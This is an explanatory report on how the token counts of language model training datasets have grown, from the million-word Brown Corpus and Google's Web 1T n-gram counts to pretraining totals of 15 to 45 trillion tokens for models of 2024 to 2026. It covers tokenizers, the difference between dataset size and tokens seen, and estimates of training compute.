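# Growth in the token counts of language model training datasets

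## Tokens, datasets and training runs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns to do this from a training dataset, a large body of writing that developers measure in tokens, which are units about the size of a word or part of a word. The largest datasets of disclosed size have grown from about a million words in the 1960s to more than 30 trillion tokens in the 2020s, although most developers of the leading closed models do not publish their counts. Some published totals cover the text that a developer collected, while others cover the text that a model processed. A trillion tokens of Chinese or program code also holds a different amount of writing from a trillion tokens of English.

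### Predicting the next token

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a program that, given some words, assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the following word.

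Training compares such predictions with real text. The error is called the loss, and it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the real text continues with "all", the loss at that point is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. Human writing is too unpredictable for the loss to reach zero, which would require the model to give every correct token a probability of 1.

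The model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. At each step of training, the software processes a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's first models of that name, gives a batch size of 4 million tokens, so a run of 1.4 trillion tokens took about 350,000 steps. Researchers call this first and largest stage pretraining. Developers then train the model to follow instructions in shorter stages, but published token counts usually refer to pretraining alone.

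### Words, bytes and tokens

Developers divide text with a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, because words work badly as the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give two reasons: Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and every larger sample of text contains words that the smaller one lacked, so no fixed list of words is ever complete.

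The most common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats. In the sequence A B D C A B E C A B, the first merge creates AB and shortens the sequence from ten units to seven, and the second creates CAB and shortens it to five. After tens of thousands of merges on a large sample, most common English words are single tokens, while rare words are still split into several. Vocabularies typically contain 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

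OpenAI's guide *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022) uses cl100k_base, the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to split the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the same token as the word after it. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary (here 83, 1609, 5963, 374, 2294 and 0), and the model works only with these numbers.

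Half of those tokens encode one unusual name, so the sentence uses more tokens per word than typical English. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) found slightly higher figures in *Will we run out of data?*, where they ran three tokenizers over 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web text. One tokenizer averaged 4.4 characters per token, or 0.8 words, since the average word took 5.5 bytes including its space. The other two averaged 4.2 characters, or 0.76 words.

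*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the size of its WebText2 training dataset in all three units, as 96 gigabytes, 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens. That works out at 4.2 bytes and 0.71 words per token, compared with the rule of thumb of 4 bytes and 0.75 to 0.8 words. For English, then, the conversion is accurate to within about ten percent. By the rule of thumb, 15 trillion tokens of English would be 11 to 12 trillion words, or about 60 terabytes of plain text.

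Other kinds of text give other ratios. Villalobos and colleagues measured several, among them these averages of characters per token:

| Text | GPT-2 tokenizer | cl100k_base |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages (RefinedWeb) | 4.2 | 4.41 |
| Books (Books3) | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 3.05 | not given |
| Program code (GitHub) | 2.53 | 3.78 |
| Mathematics problems (DM-Mathematics) | 2.22 | 2.25 |
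| Modern Chinese poetry | not given | 2.1 |

In the row for code, a terabyte of GitHub files comes to about 395 billion tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 265 billion with GPT-3.5's cl100k_base, a third fewer. The cl100k_base ratios probably hold for Meta's later datasets too, since *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that the Llama 3 tokenizer consists of GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges plus 27,744 more.

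Mathematical text uses many tokens largely because of its digits. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows a tokenizer that keeps 127 as one token but splits 677 into two, only because of which strings were frequent in the sample used to build its vocabulary. The first LLaMA tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, so a six-digit number takes six tokens. The same number takes about two with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which mostly splits numbers into groups of three digits.

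Villalobos and colleagues label the column containing the Chinese figure as characters but use the ratios elsewhere as bytes. This makes almost no difference for English, but most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text on the web. The Chinese figure of 2.1 seems more likely to be bytes per token, which would mean about 1.4 tokens per character. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's page on token usage, *Token 用量计算*, gives a ratio of about 0.6 tokens per Chinese character for its own models, and StepFun's *Pricing Overview* gives nearly the same ratio. If the 2.1 figure is in bytes, the same Chinese text can count for more than twice as many tokens with an older OpenAI tokenizer as with a Chinese company's own. Other European languages also need more tokens than English. Jurafsky and Martin put a recipe sentence through GPT-4o's tokenizer and got 18 tokens for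 14 words of English, but 33 tokens for the 16 words of the Spanish original.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokenizer hardly affects the token count. That is fair for English prose, and for a trend in which datasets grew by factors of thousands. It is less reliable for comparing two datasets of similar size when one contains a lot of code or Chinese text.

### Dataset size and tokens seen

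In this report, "dataset size" means the number of distinct tokens available to a training run, and "tokens seen" means the number of tokens the run processed, including repeats. The two numbers are equal only if the run uses the whole dataset exactly once. One full pass through a dataset is called an epoch (not to be confused with the research group Epoch AI).

The number of tokens a model sees in training is the training speed multiplied by the training time. Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA-65B for 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, each of which handled about 380 tokens a second. That makes 1.4 trillion tokens, counting repeated text each time it was used. They also give 1.4 trillion as the size of the dataset, but their breakdown by source suggests that it was somewhat smaller. The run went through Wikipedia 2.45 times and books 2.23 times, but covered only 64 percent of the code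 from GitHub.

Dividing each source's share of the 1.4 trillion tokens by its number of epochs gives an estimate of the distinct tokens in that source. *RedPajama* (2024) provides an independent check, because it rebuilt the LLaMA dataset from the published description and counted the tokens.

| Source | Share of tokens seen | Epochs | Implied distinct tokens | RedPajama's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
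| Common Crawl (web archive) | 67% | 1.10 | 853 billion | 878 billion |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 15% | 1.06 | 198 billion | 175 billion |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 98 billion | 59 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 26 billion | 24 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 28 billion | 26 billion |
| ArXiv | 2.5% | 1.06 | 33 billion | 28 billion |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 1.03 | 27 billion | 20 billion |
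| Total | 100% | | 1.26 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

Epoch AI, which maintains a widely used database of models, estimates that the dataset contained 1.34 trillion distinct tokens. It converted disk space into tokens by assuming 200 million tokens per gigabyte, and its estimate is probably a little high. By any of these estimates, the dataset contained slightly fewer tokens than the model was trained on, but the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

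Skywork-13B, a bilingual model from the Chinese company Kunlun, was trained on about half as many tokens as its dataset contains. *Skywork* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of more than 6 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English web pages, from which the training run drew 3.2 trillion. The developers had planned to stop at 2 trillion, but they saw that the model was still improving and continued for another trillion.

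The model saw some of its 3.2 trillion training tokens more than once, because Wei and colleagues repeated sources that they judged to be of high quality, such as Wikipedia. They generally repeated these no more than five times, the limit recommended by earlier studies of repeated data. Some sources ran out before training ended, so they had to add new ones. Epoch AI nonetheless lists about 3.2 trillion as both the dataset size and the number of tokens seen. Kunlun had collected roughly twice that many tokens, and the description of the dataset gives this larger total, but the model did not train on all of them. Both figures are correct, but a growth rate that mixes tokens collected with tokens seen in training will be inaccurate.

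### Training compute and active parameters

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues gave the estimate that most of the field still uses. To make one prediction, the network multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter, which is 2N operations for each token. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N. The total for D tokens seen is

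$$C \approx 6ND$$

For LLaMA-65B, with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens seen, this gives 6 × (6.52 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Over the 21 days, that is about 150 trillion operations a second on each processor. D has to be tokens seen here, because a second pass over the same page takes as much computation as the first.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the part that relates each token to earlier ones in its passage. For Skywork-13B, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula gives a total about 8 percent higher. Researchers also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numerical form (the embeddings), while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. The choice matters most for small models, where embeddings make up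 a larger share of the parameters.

For a fixed amount of compute, C, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. The ratio D/N, tokens per parameter, describes that choice. The Chinchilla study found that a ratio of 20 is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The ratio was about 21 for LLaMA-65B and about 245 for Skywork-13B.

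The equation can also be used to estimate tokens from compute, and some published token counts were probably derived this way. For Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI lists 29 trillion tokens seen but leaves the dataset size blank. Dividing its compute estimate for the model, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by six times the roughly 120 billion parameters gives the same 29 trillion. Any error in the compute estimate carries over to a token count derived from it, so such a count deserves less weight than a developer's own.

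A dense model such as LLaMA-65B uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters, and for these models their number is the N in 6ND. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using the total parameter count would make the estimate 18 times too high. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, was trained on about the same amount of text, 15.6 trillion tokens, with eleven times the compute.

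Mixture-of-experts models now dominate among the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In April 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the top three were all of this type and had a trillion parameters or more. Their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, was trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter overall and 484 per active parameter.

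## Text corpora in statistical language processing, 1960s to 2013

By 2006, Google had collected about a trillion words of English from the web, seventeen years before Meta trained LLaMA on a dataset of roughly that size. The language models of the time were tables of word counts, and they kept improving as researchers gave them more text. Neural networks began to replace these tables around 2010. The networks made better use of each word, but they took so long to train that some of the first learned from only a few million words.

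### From the Brown Corpus to Web 1T

Henry Kučera and W. Nelson Francis finished the Brown Corpus, the first widely used electronic collection of English, at Brown University in 1964. It holds about a million words, in 500 samples of roughly 2,000 words each. Kučera and Francis wanted a balanced sample of American writing for linguists to study, and a million words was enough for that.

Speech recognition needed more text. Many English phrases sound alike, so from the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM chose between possible transcriptions partly by estimating how probable each one was as English. These estimates require only plain text, and by 1992 IBM researchers were counting word sequences in 366 million words of it. Their translation system also needed paired text, so they trained it on about 1.8 million pairs of English and French sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

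Collections that people had to label or balance by hand stayed much smaller than IBM's:

| Corpus | Year | Size in words | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1964 | 1 million | American texts printed in 1961 |
| IBM's n-gram corpus | 1992 | 366 million | Mixed English text |
| Penn Treebank | 1992 | about 4.5 million | Text with grammatical labels, including 1 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* |
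| British National Corpus | 1994 | 100 million | British English, one tenth of it transcribed speech |
| English Gigaword | 2003 | 1.8 billion | News agency reports |
| Web 1T | 2006 | 1.02 trillion | Public web pages |

The largest collections grew a millionfold in the 42 years from the Brown Corpus to Web 1T, or about 39 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of that growth came in the three years after Gigaword.

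Franz and Brants (2006) announced Web 1T on behalf of Google's translation team in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*. They wrote that n-gram models had usually been trained on a few billion words at most. Google released counts of words and word sequences from web pages, but not the pages. The files, which fitted on six DVDs, list 13.6 million different words, as well as sequences of two to five words, including 315 million two-word sequences and 1.18 billion five-word sequences. They omit words that appeared fewer than 200 times and five-word sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times. Other researchers could use the files to build n-gram models, but not to train models that needed running text.

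The catalogue entry for *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006) gives a total of 1,024,908,267,229 tokens in 95 billion sentences. These are whole words and punctuation marks, unlike the word pieces that developers count today. According to a Google patent application, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), the tokens also include markers for the beginning and end of each sentence. Two markers per sentence would come to 190 billion, nearly a fifth of the total. Neither the announcement nor the catalogue entry mentions removing duplicate pages, so the count without duplicated text would probably be lower still.

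### How an n-gram model works

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. An n-gram model predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it. Brants and colleagues illustrate word counting with three tiny texts: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". For a model with n = 2, the first step is to count how often each pair of consecutive words occurs, treating the start and end of a text as words.

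| Word | then "a" | then "rose" | then "is" | then the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| a | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| rose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| is | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The second step is to divide each count by the total for its row. The word "rose" occurs four times and "is" follows it once, so the probability of "is" after "rose" is 1/4. In general, writing f for the number of times a sequence occurs,

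$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{f(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{f(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these fractions. For "a rose is a rose" it is 2/3 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 3/4, or 1/8.

The same table gives "rose is a rose" a probability of zero, because none of the three texts begins with "rose". A single missing pair makes the probability of the whole sentence zero and the loss on it infinite. More text fills in the missing pairs, but slowly. According to a 2006 blog post, *using google as language model*, a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10 billion two-word sequences and 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, while a year of the *Wall Street Journal* contains 20 million words. Even if the newspaper never repeated a three-word sequence, a year of it would cover one in 50 million of the possible three-word sequences.

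Most of those possibilities are nonsense that nobody will ever write, but the table also lacks many sequences that people do write. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (1992), Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM found 75 million different three-word sequences in their 366 million words, and 54 million of them occurred only once. From the number that occurred once, they estimated that about 15 percent of the three-word sequences in any new English text would be missing from their table. Longer sequences allow better predictions when the table contains them, but more of them are missing. A larger corpus therefore makes the existing counts more reliable and a larger n practical.

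Smoothing is the usual remedy for the zeros. It moves a little probability from sequences in the table to those that are missing, usually in proportion to how common a shorter version of the missing sequence is. Chen and Goodman (1998) compared the main methods on corpora of different sizes. The most successful family, Kneser-Ney smoothing, counts how many different words a given word has followed. "Francisco", for example, is common but nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word.

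Brants and colleagues describe a much cruder method. If a sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, such as 0.4. In the example, "rose" makes up four of the ten words, so its score at the start of a text is 0.4 × 4/10, or 0.16. "Rose is a rose" scores 0.03 instead of zero. The scores for the possible first words add up to 1.16, so they are not probabilities, but a translation program only has to compare them.

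### Banko and Brill's billion words

In the 1990s some researchers thought that adding more text no longer helped. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) quotes a 1996 finding by Kristie Seymore and Ronald Rosenfeld that the amount of training data had no noticeable effect beyond 25 million words. This was probably because they built large tables and then pruned them to save memory, which deleted most of what the extra text had added.

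Banko and Brill of Microsoft Research studied the question on a simpler task in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). A program must use the nearby words to decide which of a set of commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", fills a blank in a sentence. Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the training examples by hand. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained several standard learning methods on successively larger portions of this corpus and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

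Each tenfold increase in corpus size raised average accuracy over ten sets of words by roughly the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at a billion words. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 percent with a million words to 98.8 percent with a billion, which removed two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent.

A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, includes a learning curve for the Brown Corpus alone, which seems to flatten over its range of up to a million words. With about 20 million words, however, the worst method beat the best method's result at one million. The simplest method, which only looks up which word most often appeared between the same two neighbours, beat every other method's one-million-word result when given 10 million words. A researcher who stopped at a million words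 could easily have concluded from the curve that more text was not worth collecting.

The choice of method still mattered. The same lookup method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the method that began in last place improved a great deal. Comparisons on small corpora, which were common in the research literature, were therefore a poor guide to which method would perform best with more text. Banko and Brill note that the average training corpus at a workshop devoted to "very large corpora" had barely grown between 1995 and 2000, when the web already held over 500 billion words.

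They also examined by hand a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might fix these errors. In 42 percent, the nearby words did not show which word was correct. For example, in a sentence about departments that "evaluate weather reports", "whether" fits as well as "weather" after "evaluate". More text would not fix these errors, because the method needed to use more of the sentence.

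Training on larger corpora also depended on getting correct answers for free. Banko and Brill calculated that checking part-of-speech labels for a billion words would take 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour. They tried to avoid that kind of cost by having programs do the labelling. They trained ten versions of a classifier on a million words with correct answers, ran them over more text and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent when they searched 100 million words this way, but fell to 95.9 percent when they searched 500 million.

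### Two trillion tokens for machine translation

Language modelling needs no labels, since the text itself supplies every answer, and machine translation put this to use. To translate a French sentence f, a statistical system of the 2000s searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

$$P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is an ordinary language model of English. The second measures how well the two sentences match in meaning, and a system can learn it only from texts that exist in both languages. Such texts were scarce, but English text was plentiful, so developers could enlarge the language model almost without limit.

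In the 2007 paper "Large Language Models in Machine Translation", Thorsten Brants and his colleagues at Google trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens, splitting the counting across a large cluster of computers. The resulting tables held up to 300 billion n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing required a lot of computation at that scale, so they used a method they named "stupid backoff", which applies a fixed penalty when an n-gram is missing from the table and the program uses a shorter one instead. It performed worse than Kneser-Ney on small corpora but came close to it as the corpus grew, probably because larger tables have fewer gaps and the program needs the penalty less often.

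BLEU scores translation quality from 0 to 100 by how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. Each doubling of the language model's training data added about half a point when the new text was news or something similar. For general web pages, the gain was only about 0.15 points per doubling, so ten times more web text added about half a point. Even this gain continued up to the largest amount of data tested. Later experiments with French-English and Chinese-English translation also found a steady gain per doubling, which was smaller when the added text came from a different field.

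### The unreasonable effectiveness of data

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, turned these results into a general argument in a 2009 magazine article, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data". Its abstract, reprinted in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), contrasts language with the parts of physics that fit into short formulas such as F = ma. The three argued that language is too complicated for such formulas, and that researchers should accept the complexity and build models from the large amounts of unlabelled, noisy text that people produce anyway.

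A reader's blog post with the same title, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), picks out two pieces of practical advice from the article. One was to choose methods that can learn from unlabelled text, as pretraining does, because there is so much more of it. The other was to store all the data in a model that grows with it, as an n-gram table does, instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. The field instead adopted neural networks, which have the same number of parameters however much text they process.

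The argument was strongest for speech recognition and translation, where people already produce transcripts and translations in their ordinary work. It was weaker for tasks that need special labels, as Banko and Brill's $15 million estimate illustrates. Text quality was a lesser concern. In *Natural Language Corpus Data*, Norvig describes the trillion words behind Web 1T as containing spelling mistakes and LOL cats alongside the collected works of Dickens and Austen.

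The n-gram table itself was a more serious limit. A model with n = 5 predicts each word from only the previous four, so it cannot match a verb to a subject ten words back, no matter how much text is counted. It also treats "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" as unrelated entries, so a thousand examples of one add nothing to its estimate for the other. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira wrote that a trillion-word corpus could support a complete model for some tasks, if only researchers knew how to extract it from the data.

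### Neural models start again from millions of words

Neural networks were a better way to extract information from text than n-gram tables. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, so what a network learns about cats also improves its predictions about dogs. But neural networks needed more computation. Adding a word to an n-gram table means increasing a handful of counts by one, whereas a simple neural language model of 2010 had to score every entry in its vocabulary for each word of the text, and it went through the text several times.

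For one of the speech recognition tests in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010), Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues had 37 million words of news available but trained their networks on at most 6.4 million. Training the most complex networks still took several weeks. A mixture of such networks made about 18 percent fewer word errors than an n-gram model trained on the same amount of text. In a harder test, a mixture made about 5 percent fewer errors than an n-gram model trained on much more text. This second result contrasts with Banko and Brill's earlier finding that simple methods could overtake better ones when given extra data.

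Epoch AI's database gives data and compute estimates for several neural models of these years. Dividing one by the other shows roughly how much each word cost:

| Model | Date | Words | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (Mikolov and colleagues) | September 2010 | 6.4 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 billion |
| LSTM LM | September 2012 | 27 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 630 million |
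| DistBelief NNLM | January 2013 | 6 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 430 million |
| Word2Vec (large) | October 2013 | 33 billion | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 million |

At the 2010 rate of compute per word, training on a trillion words would have taken 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 160,000 times as much as Mikolov's run. No model in the database used that much compute before 2019.

Some early networks used more text. Epoch AI lists 850 million words for a 2011 system from NEC Laboratories and Princeton, and the last two models in the table used billions. But Google built Word2Vec to produce lists of numbers that represent words, and reduced the computation by leaving out most of the network. Recurrent networks that predict the next word did not reach a billion training words until December 2013. Many researchers continued to test new designs on the Penn Treebank's roughly 930,000 training words, some as late as 2020.

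The training corpora for n-gram models had not shrunk in the meantime. Google trained an n-gram model for voice search on 230 billion words of typed queries, and by 2013 a single computer with 140 gigabytes of memory could build one from 126 billion tokens in under three days. The fall in corpus size was therefore confined to neural networks, and a list that contains only those models omits the much larger corpora that other researchers were using at the same time.

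A growth curve that starts with the neural models of 2010 starts from this low point. The first model in Epoch AI's list to reach a trillion tokens is Google's mT5-XXL, in October 2020. That is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year over the ten years from Mikolov's 6.4 million words, but almost no growth over the fourteen years from Web 1T.

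## Reported dataset sizes from GPT-1 to the models of 2026

In 2018, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of books. Seven years later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, the largest text-only total disclosed by any developer in the table below. Token counts for the biggest models changed little in 2020 and 2021, rose about fiftyfold by the spring of 2024, and have mostly stayed between 15 and 40 trillion since. The developers of the strongest closed models publish no exact counts, and some widely used figures for their models are estimates by outsiders.

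### The record

Most of the figures up to August 2025 are also in Epoch AI's database, and the later ones come from developers' reports and filings. Developers usually publish only the number of tokens seen in pretraining, so the table gives that number unless otherwise noted.

| Year | Model | Developer | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | about 1 billion (dataset) | Estimated |
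| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | about 11 billion (dataset) | Estimated from file size |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 300 billion | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 270 billion | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 300 billion | Disclosed |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 1.4 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 780 billion | Disclosed |
| 2023 | LLaMA-65B | Meta | 1.4 trillion | Disclosed |
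| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 13 trillion | Estimated from a leak |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 2 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | 15 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 18 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 14.8 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | 30 trillion (dataset, with images and video) | Disclosed |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 36 trillion | Disclosed |
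| 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 15.5 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 23 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 23 trillion | Estimated from compute |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 150 trillion | Estimated from compute |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | more than 10 trillion | Disclosed as a range |
| 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | unknown | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | Arcee | 17 trillion | Disclosed |
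| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | more than 10 trillion | Disclosed as a range |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 33 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 20 trillion | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 45 trillion (with images, audio and video) | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | unknown | Not in the launch post |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 15.1 trillion | Disclosed |
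| 2026 | AliceAI-Foundation-80B | Yandex | 17.5 trillion | Disclosed |

Some of these numbers differ from Epoch AI's, which are in "datapoints" and sometimes count words rather than tokens. In the clearest example, Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI lists 1.5 trillion for the first and 2.0 trillion for the second. The lower figure is 2 trillion tokens converted at 0.75 words each. PaLM's entry of 580 billion is 780 billion tokens converted in the same way, and GPT-3's 370 billion matches a conversion of the 499 billion tokens that OpenAI had collected for it. Converting to words lowers the count by a quarter, which hardly matters over a thousandfold rise but could easily reverse the order of two models from the same year.

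### Three hundred billion tokens, 2020 to 2021

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the next year and a half, developers of the largest English models made them bigger but trained them on about the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and used nearly three times GPT-3's training compute, but was trained on slightly fewer tokens. Gopher, from December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

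Enough text existed for larger training datasets. DeepMind had collected about 2.3 trillion tokens for Gopher and used roughly 13 percent of them. Google had already trained mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with only 13 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in 2020. Developers of the largest models were following Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation to spend most additional compute on parameters.

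DeepMind overturned that advice in March 2022 with Chinchilla, which used slightly less compute than Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. It outperformed Gopher on most tests.

Other developers took about a year to match Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, was trained on 180 billion, and Epoch AI lists 380 billion for BLOOM in July and 400 billion for GLM-130B in August. Some of these projects had started before DeepMind published its result. LLaMA reached 1.4 trillion in February 2023, and Llama 2 used 2 trillion that July.

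Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, seven and a half times as many as Llama 2 nine months earlier. Alibaba's datasets grew from 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B in November 2023 to 7 trillion for Qwen2, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025, a twelvefold increase in seventeen months. Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters can't explain these increases, because the models hardly grew. The largest Llama 3 model at the April launch had 70 billion parameters, the same as the largest Llama 2.

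### Between 15 and 40 trillion since 2024

In the nineteen months since Qwen3's release, no disclosed text-only count in the table has passed its 36 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the closest counts, 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models and 32 trillion for the smaller, more than double the total for DeepSeek-V3.

Several other large models of 2026 used about half as much. Arcee, an American company, reports 17 trillion tokens for its 400-billion-parameter model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and 10 trillion for two smaller ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes 15 trillion tokens of varied text followed by 5 trillion of higher quality. Yandex, the Russian search company, reports 17.5 trillion in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The typical disclosed total for a new model is therefore still close to that of Llama 3 in 2024.

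The highest disclosed total of any kind is 45 trillion tokens, for Inkling, the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab. Willison (2026) notes in *Inkling* that this total includes text, images, audio and video, and that the company's training-data documentation contains almost nothing of interest. The text share could be well below Qwen3's 36 trillion.

Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for each Llama 4 model, which is Meta's figure for the whole mixture of text, images and video. Meta's model card lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which is more than the dataset contained, and about 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, which is less. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figures by six times the 17 billion active parameters gives the same two numbers.

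Larger models are not always trained on more text, even within one family. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, describes six models. The 375-billion-parameter flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, while four models with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters were each trained on 22 trillion. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with about 23 billion active parameters, so by the 6ND formula the 32-billion-parameter dense model took twice as much pretraining compute as the flagship. The smallest model was trained on only 5 trillion tokens, but this count is not quite comparable with the others because its vocabulary is a quarter the size of theirs, so the same text makes more tokens.

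Developers also differ in which training stages they count. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon flagship was trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, in a stage called mid-training. Including that stage would raise the total to 17 trillion.

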